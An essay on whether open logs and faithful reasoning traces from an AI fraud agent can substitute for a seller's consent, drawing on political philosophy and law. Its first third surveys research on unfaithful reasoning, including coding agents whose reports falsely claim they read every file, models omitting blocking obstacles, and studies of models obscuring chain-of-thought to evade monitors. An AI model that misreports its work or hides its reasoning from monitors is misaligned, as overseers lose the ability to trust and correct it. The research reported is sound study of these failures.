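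The researchers call reasoning "decorative" when the steps make no difference and the model does as well without them. That word is too harsh if it means the text is false. If the agent has three good grounds for suspending the seller and its trace lists all three, the decision stands when one is deleted because two remain, but the trace was still accurate. One of the researchers' examples is a film review that reads "very, very slow". Every step GPT-5.4 wrote about it pointed towards a negative verdict, so no single step was needed. The deletion test measures how far an answer depends on the written text. A low score is a reason to look for hidden factors, but the planted hints are better evidence that they exist.

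The models whose answers depended most on their reasoning steps were also more sycophantic, meaning they gave way more easily to an opinion in the prompt. This would be a serious flaw in a fraud agent, because a buyer could win a refund by sounding confident.

### When the agent acts or reports on its work

Both kinds of test compare a trace with an answer. But an agent also acts, and its actions can differ from its stated reasoning. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, studied this in Alpamayo-R1, an Nvidia driving model that produces a written rationale and a planned path for the car. They ran it three times on each of 100 recorded road scenes and found a mean consistency of 48.3% between the stated reasoning and the planned movement.

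The rates for particular actions are easier to interpret. When the rationale stated that the car would keep its lane or nudge sideways, the planned path always matched. The path matched 69.0% of the time when the rationale stated that the car would slow down, and 62.1% of the time when it stated that the car would stop. In the remaining stopping cases, the planned path kept the car moving. All of these rates are above the 48.3% average, and Mayumu and colleagues do not explain the gap, so the average deserves less weight than the stopping rate.

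The researchers also blurred the camera images and covered a tenth of each one, as rain or a dirty lens might. In 38 of 265 usable runs, the path changed but the rationale stayed word for word the same, so anyone monitoring only the text would have missed the change.

The study covers one driving model, and its design makes mismatches more likely because separate parts of the system produce the words and the path. The link is closer in a language model that writes its reasoning and then issues a command. But a marketplace could easily build a system like the driving model by accident. If one model scores the seller for fraud and a second writes the reasoning that goes on file, that reasoning is only a guess at what produced the score.

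Agents also write reports when they finish a task, but these are less reliable than the log. For *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 current agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with a transcript showing which files the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, the report did not disclose this, and often stated that the agent had read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with misleading reports as in the runs where they covered every file.

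OpenAI found a related problem in its newest models in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) is not reassured by the similar scores on the other tests because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

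This kind of omission could decide the seller's case. If the file with her delivery receipts failed to load, the agent might report only that it reviewed her account and found no proof of delivery. A reader would assume the inquiry was complete. A log written by the surrounding software would include the failed attempt to open the file, and she could then ask for a proper review.

### When a trace is informative

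The case against trusting reasoning traces comes largely from tasks that a model can do without writing anything down. How well people's written reasoning reflects their thinking also depends on the task. Someone who multiplies two four-digit numbers on paper leaves a record of how she got the answer, because she could not have done it in her head. If she writes a page on why she distrusts a stranger's face, the reasons she gives may have little to do with what caused her distrust.

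Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They repeated earlier experiments with hints but made them hard to use, so the model had to work through them in writing. The traces then showed what the model was doing. Models could learn to obscure their reasoning, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Emmons and colleagues conclude that traces can be very useful for catching serious misconduct that takes planning. They are less hopeful about audits for bias, where a trace may be a rationalisation.

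*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) found a similar divide by another method. Khanzadeh rewrote the first step of an agent's reasoning to contradict the original, then let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases. The evidence is thin because it comes from 30 traces by an agent that used GPT-4o, an old model. The agent also often corrected the contradiction in a later step, and a trace that includes the correction may be a fair account of how the agent reached its answer.

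Basu and Chakraborty provide the best evidence on both sides. Two of the models they tested performed very poorly without written steps. MiniMax-M2.5 got almost no film reviews right when it had to answer at once, and when it wrote out its reasoning, deleting a step changed the answer 37% of the time. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written steps and 2% without them, but deleting any one step changed only about 1% of its answers, so it needed to write out its reasoning but rarely depended on a particular step. A trace is therefore more informative overall when the task is difficult, but any given line in it may not have affected the answer.

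The seller's suspension is probably one of the easier tasks, because deciding whether a burst of refund demands looks like fraud is a quick classification from familiar signs, much like judging a film review. It would be somewhat harder if the signs conflicted, for example if she also had ten years of excellent ratings. In an experiment with invented reviews, deleting a step from the trace changed Claude Opus's verdict 3% of the time when the review contained a single cue and 35% of the time when it praised one thing and condemned another. The trace is therefore more likely to be informative in a close case, though 35% is still not much to rely on.

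A newer worry is that models may learn to control what they write in their reasoning traces. In March 2026 this looked unlikely, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this difficulty as a safeguard. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra's traces as less revealing than its predecessor's, perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the decline mainly affects the quick judgements for which traces were already weakest.

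### Whether the real reasons matter

A defender of the marketplace could accept all this and reply that people are no better. A judge may dislike a witness because of his accent, then write a careful opinion that cites only the statute. The appeal court will review the opinion without ever learning about the judge's bias.

In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue that an AI system's lack of motives is irrelevant if it can produce justifying reasons as well as a human can: "What matters is the quality of the justificatory reasons, and only that." They are responding to the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that administrative law is concerned with the considerations an official actually had in mind. On that view, people are not black boxes, because one can ask them for their reasons and question the answers. Slosser and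 Olsen reply that human motives are hidden too, and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies the decision. An official who has to defend a decision reconstructs the institution's reasons and leaves out her own.

For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether the stated reason is what led the agent to act. Similarly, it doesn't matter how a mathematician found a proof, because anyone can check each line. If the law required the marketplace to freeze the accounts of everyone on a sanctions list, and the seller was on the list, it would hardly matter what prompted the agent to freeze the account. The law would already have determined the correct outcome, and the stated reason would be enough to establish it.

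Her actual suspension is different because the marketplace had a choice. If everything in the trace is true, nine demands did arrive within an hour, that is unusual for a shop of her size, and the marketplace's rules allow either a suspension or a warning on this ground. The decision passes if it is judged by quality alone. But the agent would have sent only a warning to a seller with the same nine demands and a different postcode. She lost her income because of her postcode, but her file doesn't mention that reason, and she could check every sentence of the trace without finding an error.

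Concealing the postcode's role also makes the trace a poor guide to what she should change. She might reasonably decide to pack her cameras better and answer buyers faster. That could reduce the refund demands, but the agent would still treat her more harshly than sellers elsewhere. If she challenges the decision, she will focus on the nine demands, and she could win that argument without anyone examining the postcode.

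Courts sometimes check whether a stated reason was the real one, even when it would have been good enough. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the American government said it needed a citizenship question on the census to get data for enforcing voting rights. The Supreme Court accepted that the Secretary of Commerce had the power to add the question and that the evidence could support his choice. It still sent the decision back because the record showed that he had settled on the question first and found the reason afterwards, which made the reason seem "contrived". In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), prosecutors in a murder trial had rejected every remaining Black candidate for the jury and given a neutral reason for each. Their notes, which came out years later, marked the Black candidates' names in green, and several of the reasons applied equally well to white candidates they had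 kept.

Slosser and Olsen could best reply that quality should include consistency. If nine demands in an hour is a good reason to suspend this seller, it is an equally good reason to suspend the others, and a marketplace that only warns them is not applying the reason it gives. Slosser and Olsen do stress that institutions must be able to guard against persuasive but false explanations. But no reader can judge consistency from a single trace. Someone has to compare the seller's case with others and find out what led to the different outcomes, which amounts to looking for the explanation that quality alone was supposed to make unnecessary.

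Unlike a judge, the marketplace's agent can be made to decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision. Suppose the marketplace runs the seller's case 200 times with her own postcode and the agent suspends her 160 times (80%), then runs it 200 times with another postcode and the agent suspends her 60 times (30%). In every 100 runs with her postcode there are 80 suspensions, and at most 30 of those would also have happened with the other postcode. The chance that the postcode made the difference in her case is therefore at least 50 in 80, or 62.5%. People may have to put up with hidden motives in judges because there is no practical way to find them, but a company that could run this test in an afternoon has less of an excuse for not checking what influences its agent's decisions.

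To rerun the case, the marketplace needs a log of exactly what the agent received, along with the model's version and settings. Engineers with access to the model's internals can also use activation patching, one of the methods Barez and colleagues recommend. It copies internal values from one run into another to see which of them change the result. Outsiders usually cannot do either, so the seller needs the marketplace to run the test, or someone with the power to compel it to. Testing whether the postcode affected the decision also requires someone to suspect that it did.

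## The argument that transparency can replace consent

Suppose, generously, that the marketplace has fixed every fault in its records. Software outside the agent writes a complete log, the reasoning trace is faithful, and engineers have rerun the camera seller's case with other postcodes and published the results. The seller reads and understands all of it. Any remaining problem with her suspension then cannot come from defects in today's logs and traces.

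The substitution argument is the argument that this openness gives the agent's decision the authority her consent would have given it. It has three premises:

1. Consent matters because of what it secures for the person who gives it.
2. Anything that secures the same things gives the same authority.
3. Open logs and faithful reasoning traces secure those things.

If all three are true, the agent has authority over the seller although she never agreed to let it judge her.

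The first premise explains why consent doesn't count when someone gives it in ignorance or at gunpoint. If saying "I agree" were enough by itself, the speaker's situation would not matter. It does matter, presumably because consent is supposed to do something for her, such as letting her see what is coming and avoid it. The second premise then looks like common sense. A shop that asks for a receipt as proof of purchase should also accept a bank statement that proves the same thing.

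The third premise is most plausible when compared with the consent people actually give. The seller learned nothing about AI agents by ticking a box, but she can read in the log what the agent did, minute by minute. The man who left a camera with her to sell can also read the published records, even though the marketplace had no way of asking for his consent. A company with millions of sellers could plausibly claim that open records serve the purpose of consent better than a ticked box does.

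### Who holds parts of the argument

Support for the argument is piecemeal and mostly concerns the third premise. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the difficulty of supervising human leaders. Monitoring a minister day and night might be valuable, but few ministers would agree to it. AI systems, by contrast, "could be designed from the ground up to be fully transparent". The author hopes that AI could help organisations avoid lying and taking bribes with 99.99% reliability. But the author wants AI to augment officials, not replace them, and does not claim that transparency makes consent unnecessary.

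The idea that openness persuades people to accept how they are governed is much older. Jeremy Bentham held that publishing parliamentary debates compels members to do their duty, which secures the people's trust and their consent to legislation, as Novak (2025) recounts. Bentham thus expected publicity to lead to consent, whereas the substitution argument needs publicity to be enough without it. Even Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who want health insurers to publish their reasons for refusing treatment, require a means of appeal.

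### Four things consent secures

Whether transparency can replace consent depends on what consent provides. Four things seem important: knowledge, the power to refuse, protection from arbitrary treatment, and a link between the decision and reasons the person affected can accept.

Transparency can give people the knowledge they need if it comes early enough. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, an earlier version of his paper on democratic duties of explanation, describes what people would need to know, including the rules the system applied, the data its developers trained it on, whether a slight change in the input would have reversed the result, and which people's choices led to that result. The marketplace could publish all of this. But the seller needed most of it before she listed her first camera, and she received the log of her suspension only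 afterwards. For transparency to match consent, the marketplace would also have to publish its rules and test results in advance.

Transparency cannot give people the power to refuse. If a surgeon tells a patient exactly what he is going to do, films the operation and gives her the recording, but would have operated whatever she said, he has assaulted her, even though she knows more than most patients do. Similarly, the seller now knows why the agent froze $4,180, but the money stays frozen even if she objects.

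A defender of the argument could point out that openness gives people some indirect power. Sellers who read the records can leave, tell a newspaper or organise a protest, and a company that has to publish its mistakes may well make fewer of them. But a seller needs somewhere else to go if she leaves, and other people to join her if she protests. With consent, one person can block the decision by saying no, even for a bad reason. The marketplace could give the seller some of that power by offering her a human reviewer, whether or not it opens its records.

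Openness does more to protect people from arbitrary treatment, because outsiders can more easily catch an agent that treats similar sellers differently. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of Lazar's examples, shows the value and limits of this protection. An automated system sent debt notices to people who, by its calculation, had received too much in benefits. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who earned $26,000 in the first half, then claimed benefits for the second half with no earnings, appeared to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. The national ombudsman described this averaging in a public report in April 2017, but the government continued to raise debts on averaging alone until November 2019, when it faced challenges in court. Knowing the rule helped people fight it, but they needed a court to make the government stop.

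*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of any agent's capacity for arbitrary interference, even if the agent never uses it. A log can show the seller that the agent did not act arbitrarily this time. But she is still unfree by Pettit's definition if the marketplace can change its rules at will, even if it publishes the new ones.

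Arbitrary decisions may be wrong for reasons other than being hidden. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. If that is the real objection to opaque systems, publishing the record does not remove it. The seller might read the log and learn that the agent never looked at their ten years of excellent ratings.

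Finally, consent links the decision to the person's own judgement. Transparency can show her the reasons for the decision, but whether she can accept them depends on how good they are. Reuben Binns proposes that people who disagree about an automated decision could appeal to public reasons, John Rawls's term for reasons that draw only on generally accepted beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such reasons can settle the detailed questions that automated systems raise. For instance, suppose one setting of the fraud agent catches 90 of every 100 fraudsters and wrongly freezes 40 honest sellers, while a milder setting catches 70 and wrongly freezes 5. Reasonable people will disagree about which is better, even after the marketplace publishes the numbers.

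Stone and Mittelstadt concede that agreement is more likely in a fairly uniform group, such as a profession. Dealers in old cameras might share enough beliefs about honest trading to accept most of the agent's reasons, though their buyers might not. Transparency could help a lot in such a group, because people cannot accept reasons they have never seen.

### The friend with open books

The second premise is easier to test with an example that doesn't involve AI. Stone and Mittelstadt's skilled investor is not entitled to manage his reckless friend's money, even if he would do it well. Suppose he logs into her account every night, moves some of her savings from risky shares into a sensible fund, and sends her a complete list of his trades the next morning, with his honest reasons. She reads the lists, finds nothing wrong with them and is 8% richer by the end of the year.

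He still has no right to trade with her money, because she is entitled to manage it herself, even badly. His openness makes his conduct less sinister than secret trading would be, but if she tells him to stop, he cannot justify continuing by replying that she has seen all the records.

The defender might call this example unfair because the friend has no power to refuse, so open books don't give her everything that consent would. Suppose the investor sends her his list of trades the evening before, and she can cancel any of them by replying "no". His position is now much better. If she reads the lists and lets the trades go ahead, knowing she could stop them, she has probably consented, just as a board can agree to move a meeting by staying silent. But his books were already open, so the improvement comes from her veto.

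This is a serious problem for the substitution argument. If what consent secures does not include the power to refuse, the friend's case is a counterexample to the second premise. If it does include that power, the second premise may be true, but the third is false because transparency does not give anyone the power to refuse.

The first premise may also be incomplete. Suppose the friend's sister holds the veto and uses it exactly as the friend would have wanted. The friend is as safe from bad trades as if she held the veto herself, but the investor still seems to need permission from the friend herself. If so, consent matters partly because it leaves the choice with a particular person, and an arrangement that bypasses her cannot do that.

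Stone and Mittelstadt explain the friend's case by distinguishing how someone may use power from who may hold it. Rules about how to decide describe what a power should be like, but they do not determine who is entitled to it. They ask why Magistrate Smith may set someone's bail and Joe may not. Joe might write clearer reasons than the magistrate and publish them sooner, but he would still not be entitled to set bail.

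If openness were enough for authority, several people could have authority over the same matter at once. Suppose a second investor also keeps perfectly open books and wants to move the friend's savings into government bonds. The friend cannot have a duty to let both men manage the same money in incompatible ways, so something other than the quality of their records must determine which of them, if either, may manage it. The same would be true if the seller's payment company ran an equally open agent that ordered the release of the money the marketplace's agent had frozen.

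Good procedures and aims can still justify using power without authority, all things considered. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose government was plainly illegitimate but had good reason to enforce the law against murder. Likewise, a short freeze might be justified if it were the only way to stop a large theft. The seller would then have less reason to complain, but the marketplace would still not have a general right to judge her.

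### Lazar's argument from publicity

Lazar connects openness with authority more closely. He bases authority on authorisation, though he accepts that this is one possible view among others. Like consent, authorisation makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong, so Lazar expects the two to have similar conditions.

One argument for transparency is that people must know what they are authorising. A public that lets someone use power in secret is like a patient who agrees to a procedure without asking what it is.

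The authorisation must also be public. Lazar imagines a car owner who goes abroad and lets someone else use the car. A neighbour who sees a stranger about to drive it away has good reason to stop him, unless the owner has warned the neighbour or given the driver something to show, such as the keys. The owner's permission is not fully effective if nobody else can find out about it.

Finally, people must be able to withdraw their authorisation, as they can withdraw consent. They cannot easily withdraw it, or know whether it is still in force, without a public sign that they gave it.

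Unlike permission, authorisation also gives people a reason to obey. Lazar illustrates this with a town that decides to appoint 1,000 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies each one directly, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter she did not drop. A genuine constable's order would give her some reason to do it, but she has no way to check that he is one. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give its constables authority and failed.

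From this he derives a publicity requirement: the people who authorise power must be able to determine that its holders have authority and use it legitimately. The requirement is met if a reasonably competent citizen could establish these things when necessary, so power holders need not explain every decision to every person. An explanation of the whole decision system may do as well as an explanation of one case.

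If Lazar is right, openness is necessary for authority, but the substitution argument requires it to be sufficient. A variation on his example shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 residents appoint themselves litter constables. They publish their names and photographs and post every penalty online with a video and a page of reasons. Anyone can check everything about them, including the fact that the town never appointed them, but they still have no more authority than any other resident.

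Transparency can even show that a decision-maker lacks authority. Lazar wants an audit trail that leads from each decision back to the public that authorised it. He thinks this trail is sometimes incomplete in copyright enforcement. Governments have left much of this enforcement to online platforms, which avoid liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly. The platforms have an incentive to remove too much, and Lazar thinks they are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation. A full explanation of their algorithms would reveal this. Similarly, if the marketplace opened all its records, the seller might find that its authority to freeze her money came only from a decision by its own managers.

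A critic could dispute Lazar's verdict on the secret constables by arguing that they do have authority, and that the passer-by is just blameless for ignoring an order she cannot verify. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* describes a soldier, Anthony, who cannot find out whether the war he is fighting is moral. The war may still be unjust, and authority may likewise exist where nobody can recognise it. This is a reasonable doubt about Lazar's argument, but it does not help the marketplace, because it makes openness less important to authority.

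Entirely public rules have also failed to give anyone a genuine right to rule. Under the doctrine of coverture, a married woman generally could not keep property in her own name, because the law treated her as an extension of her husband. William Blackstone explained coverture in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* in 1765, but a wife who read him and understood her position still had no say over her property. *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (Jørgensen, 2023), a reply to Lazar, uses coverture to show that law, like software, can control people by withholding an option instead of forbidding anything. Jørgensen recommends starting from the people subject to power and asking what justifies each limit on their options.

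### Kant's test of publicity

Immanuel Kant's principle of publicity, from an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), might seem to offer more support. Kant holds that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim (the principle the person acts on) is incompatible with being made public, for instance because announcing it would defeat its purpose. One of his examples is a state that makes promises to its allies but intends to break them whenever its survival is at stake. If it announced this, other states would avoid allying with it.

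Some marketplace policies would fail the test. Suppose a marketplace froze sellers' balances to earn interest on them. It would have to hide this policy, because sellers who knew about it would withdraw their money every evening.

But passing the test is weak evidence that a policy is just. Kant himself warned that a maxim can be made public without being just, since "no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans". A small marketplace that announced "we freeze accounts whenever we like" would lose its sellers to competitors, but a dominant one could publish the same policy and keep them. Companies therefore risk least by being open when their users would lose too much by leaving, which is also when those users' consent means least.

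Kant also proposed an affirmative principle, that maxims which need publicity to succeed are in harmony with right. He reasoned that a policy that works only when the public knows about it must fit the public's own aims. He put off developing the idea, and as it stands it seems too permissive. A protection racket also needs publicity, because shopkeepers pay only if they have heard what happens to those who refuse. The principle also would not cover the seller's suspension, which would have worked equally well in secret.

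Neither principle requires the marketplace to publish its exact fraud thresholds, which would mostly help fraudsters. It could announce that it keeps them confidential. Lazar proposes giving such details to the public's representatives, as armed forces should do with decisions they cannot explain to an enemy.

### Authority from good service

The defender could drop the first premise and deny that authority depends on consent. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do.

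The account sets two main conditions for legitimate authority. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that people are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The second, the independence condition, is that complying with reason is more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself.

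In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) illustrates the account with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member may have no opinion about inflatable slides, but she wants the club to run well, and the board is better placed to judge the risks. She therefore has reason to follow the ban without judging the safety risks herself. The ban also replaces the reasons the board has already weighed, including how fun the slides would be, so she is not supposed to weigh them again.

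Some of the fraud agent's work fits this account well. The seller has a reason to refund buyers who received faulty cameras, but she is a poor judge in her own case. Suppose an audit of 1,000 old disputes finds that sellers judged 700 correctly and the agent 950. The seller would probably treat her buyers more fairly by accepting the agent's rulings than by relying on her own judgement.

Records matter here because Raz thought an authority's subjects must be able to know that it meets the two conditions. Otherwise, he argued, their belief in its authority would be "haphazard". Audits and years of open logs could give the seller good evidence that the agent serves her.

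This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only consent can create authority, but it no longer treats transparency as the substitute for consent. The agent's authority would come from its performance, and the logs would be evidence of it. If a trusted auditor found the same success rate in sealed records, the agent would have an equally good claim to authority. An agent that published everything but decided half its cases wrongly would have no such claim.

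The service conception also supports the suspension less well than it supports refund rulings. An honest seller had no reason to stop trading before the agent told her to, so the order does not clearly help her comply with her reasons. The best answer is that she has reason to support a system of fraud control, which cannot work if everyone who feels innocent ignores it. That might justify making her wait a few days for a review, but hardly an indefinite loss of income.

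Evidence about suspensions is also harder to obtain. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the buyer can send photographs, but if it wrongly suspends a seller, even a complete log cannot show whether she would have delivered the next fifty cameras. Lazar makes the general point that an intervention may shape the outcome that someone is trying to measure. The marketplace could get round this by letting a random one in twenty flagged sellers keep trading under supervision and counting how many turn out to be honest.

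Many philosophers, including Himma in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, object that Raz confuses good judgement with a right to rule. People often have good reason to follow an expert's advice. A patient who ignores her doctor's advice to walk more is usually being foolish, but she does not violate the doctor's rights. David Estlund calls the step from superior knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Raz considers a related complaint, that his account omits any special link between rulers and ruled, such as consent might create.

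The independence condition gives Raz a partial answer. He can say that the investor has no authority over his friend because people should run their own finances, even badly. This reasoning applies less strongly to the seller, because a decision about fraud also affects her buyers' money, and she can't reasonably insist on making that decision herself. The service conception is therefore more plausible for the marketplace than for the investor, at least when the agent settles disputes between people.

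Placani doubts that people can know whether Raz's conditions hold. One reason is that "complying better with reason" is vague, and there may be no common scale for comparing it with the value of deciding for oneself. Placani also argues that the normal justification thesis gives a person reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not reason to believe that it is. Raz could reply that meeting his conditions makes an authority legitimate, so anyone who knows they are met has reason to believe it is legitimate. The vagueness objection is harder to answer, because a 95% success rate in refund disputes does not measure how much the seller's independence is worth.

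### Authorisation by a democracy

Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously hopeful that authority could also come from the public as a whole. They argue that living with other people always limits a person's freedom, so the real objection to power is that some people get to decide for others. Democracy meets this objection by giving everyone equal influence over the decisions that govern them.

A parliament could pass a law that lets marketplaces use AI agents to suspend sellers, provided the agent freezes only disputed sums, a person reviews every suspension within three days, and sellers can appeal to an outside body. The marketplace's authority would then come from the law. A democratic community can authorise power over all its members, so this authority would extend to the man with the camera, who could never have consented individually.

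Stone and Mittelstadt consider several objections. Members of parliament have more influence than ordinary voters, but elections, clear policy mandates and ways to contest decisions can keep them answerable. Most voters know little about machine learning, but they don't have to make technical decisions. Governments already license insurers, set capital requirements and forbid discrimination, but leave insurers to calculate premiums. A harder problem is that money and education give some citizens far more influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democracy can still provide some.

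Lazar also prefers authorisation to individual consent as a basis for private digital power. He argues that a person's agreement to a badly governed platform means something only if she could have chosen a well-governed one. Good governance is expensive, so the bad platform can claim valid consent only because a competitor spends more to govern well. Lazar thinks this is unfair and rewards companies for governing badly.

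A private company does not need the same authorisation as a government department. Lazar distinguishes between power exercised in the public's name, on its behalf, and merely by its leave. A tax office acts in the public's name, a platform that enforces copyright law for the state acts on the public's behalf, and an ordinary shop acts by the public's leave. The marketplace probably falls between the platform and the shop. In the later version of his paper, Lazar describes governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works. A marketplace that decides what counts as fraud and excludes people for it seems to be governing, even if its sellers think of it as a shop.

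Democratic authorisation is the most promising way to bind people who have not individually consented, but it has limits. A seller in one country has no vote in the country where the marketplace is based, so she depends on her own parliament to regulate it. Democratic authorisation also does not satisfy those who think authority requires each person's own agreement. Simmons, for example, concludes that most citizens have no general duty to obey even a democratic state, because they have never consented to it.

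Open logs would let regulators and sellers check whether the agent froze only the disputed sums and whether a person reviewed each case in time. But the logs would not authorise anything. If the marketplace published its records and parliament did nothing, parliament's silence would not amount to authorisation, just as the seller's return to trading did not amount to consent.

### When people cannot follow the reasoning

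All these proposals assume that people can understand what they read. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways and at roughly similar levels, which he calls cognitive comparability. Nobody had to state this assumption because all rulers were human. It might fail for a very capable AI system, and Rost examines the extreme case of a superintelligent system with limited but binding powers.

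He separates two problems that people often treat as one. Reasoning is opaque if outsiders cannot access it, and incomprehensible if they could not follow it even with full access. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, is opaque but not incomprehensible. It is a fairly simple statistical model, but defendants could not inspect it because its maker claimed trade secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they received warnings about its limitations. Publishing the code would have solved most of the opacity problem, but it would not help with an agent whose reasoning people could not follow.

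A diligent citizen can follow a 200-page judicial opinion because she and the judge reason in similar ways. If an agent's reasoning were incomprehensible, she could have a complete log and a faithful trace and still be unable to tell whether its reasons were good, however diligent she was. Under Lazar's publicity requirement, even an agent that parliament had properly authorised might then lack authority, because citizens could not determine whether it was using its power legitimately.

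Rost adds that several safeguards would fail together if overseers could no longer evaluate an agent independently. They would lose the ability to understand its reasons, question its answers and know when to impose a penalty. Central banks, by contrast, can be rather opaque and still answer to legislators, who can replace the bank's leaders. Legislators and their advisers understand enough economics to judge whether inflation is on target, so weakness in one safeguard does not weaken the others. An agent's good track record would also be less reassuring, because a sufficiently capable agent could influence the measures people use to assess it. This also threatens the service conception, which otherwise offers the easiest way to accept a system that nobody fully understands.

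Rost anticipates the objection that he chose standards a superintelligent system is bound to fail. He answers that existing institutions meet the same standards to varying degrees, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and algorithmic sentencing doing worse on legitimacy. This shows that the standards are not impossibly strict, but it leaves open whether a very different kind of ruler should have to meet them. Someone who cared only about results could still reject the demand for understandable reasons, but would need another way to tell whether the results were good.

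The camera seller's case is far from this extreme, because anyone can understand a concern about nine refund demands in an hour. Her suspension would be harder to understand if the agent had based it on a faint pattern across forty million accounts that no analyst could put into words. She could ask another AI system to explain the pattern, but then she would have to trust that system's explanation.

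However, citizens can learn much of what they need to know without following the agent's reasoning. Lazar stresses that explanations should cover who authorised a decision, what procedure the system followed and what evidence it used. People can also set limits that are easy to check, and Rost suggests restricting such systems to areas where people can judge the outcomes. A rule that no freeze may last more than three days without a human decision would work even if nobody understood why the agent had chosen this seller, because people could check compliance with just a calendar and an accurate log.

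## Whether people read notices and terms

Sellers can check whether a freeze has exceeded a three-day limit only if they know the limit exists. The marketplace would probably put it in the terms that sellers accept when they sign up, along with its rules on fraud and a statement that an AI agent decides suspensions. Unlike the log of a suspension, these terms are available before a seller decides whether to join. Researchers have spent almost twenty years measuring how many people read such terms, mostly in software licences and privacy policies.

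### Two shoppers in a thousand

The best evidence comes from records of real shopping. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those shoppers read only a small part of it.

An earlier version of the paper, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), covers 66 companies and describes the method in detail. The data came from a panel of American households that had installed software recording every page they visited and how long they stayed. The researchers kept only companies that posted their licence but did not require buyers to agree to it at checkout, so almost anyone who opened a licence had chosen to. Because it was less clear who counted as a shopper, they tried counting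 everyone who viewed two pages, everyone who viewed five, and only those who began to pay. At companies that charged for their software, the share of shoppers who opened a licence was at most 0.17% under every definition.

Even that figure overstates how many people read the licence, because it includes anyone who had it open for as little as one second. The median visit lasted 29 seconds, but the average licence was about 2,300 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read.

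These records date from January 2007, and terms have not become easier to read since then. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) cites research showing that privacy policies have grown longer and much harder to read over more than twenty years.

### Whether a few careful readers protect everyone

Low readership would matter less if the few people who read terms protected everyone else. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that they can. A company that can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer both the same terms. If enough readers would refuse to buy on bad terms, the company would lose more from the lost sales than it would save through those terms, so it offers good terms to everyone. American scholars and judges have often relied on this informed-minority hypothesis when arguing that courts and legislatures should leave standard contracts alone.

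It would also help the substitution argument, because the camera seller would not need to have read about the AI agent herself if enough careful sellers had read about it and would have left because of unfair terms.

The hypothesis holds only if enough buyers read the terms. Suppose a company can sell a program to a thousand people for $50 each. Copies cost it nothing, but promising technical support would cost it $10 per copy. If the company includes support, it earns 1,000 × $40 = $40,000. If it leaves support out, it loses everyone who reads the licence and earns $50 from each of the others. With two readers, that comes to 998 × $50 = $49,900. Including support is more profitable only if more than 200 of the thousand would read the licence and decide not to buy without it.

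In general, if *p* is the price, *c* the extra cost of good terms and *r* the share of buyers who read, good terms are more profitable when *p* − *c* is more than (1 − *r*)*p*, that is, when *r* is greater than *c*/*p*. Bakos and colleagues put the cost of a year's support at roughly 20% of the price, so the share of readers they observed was about 200 times too small. If two buyers in a thousand read the terms of a $50 program, the company gains from offering better terms only if they cost it less than ten cents per sale.

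This is strong evidence against the hypothesis in the market where it was tested. Too few people read the licences to keep the terms fair. The terms may still have been fair for other reasons, such as companies' fear for their reputation, and other research has found software licences that are less one-sided than the law would allow.

The hypothesis looks even weaker for the marketplace. It depends on readers leaving, and a seller who reads about the agent but stays because she needs the income puts no pressure on the marketplace. The marketplace can also identify some of the sellers who read, such as large ones whose lawyers study contracts, and could offer them better terms while leaving everyone else's unchanged.

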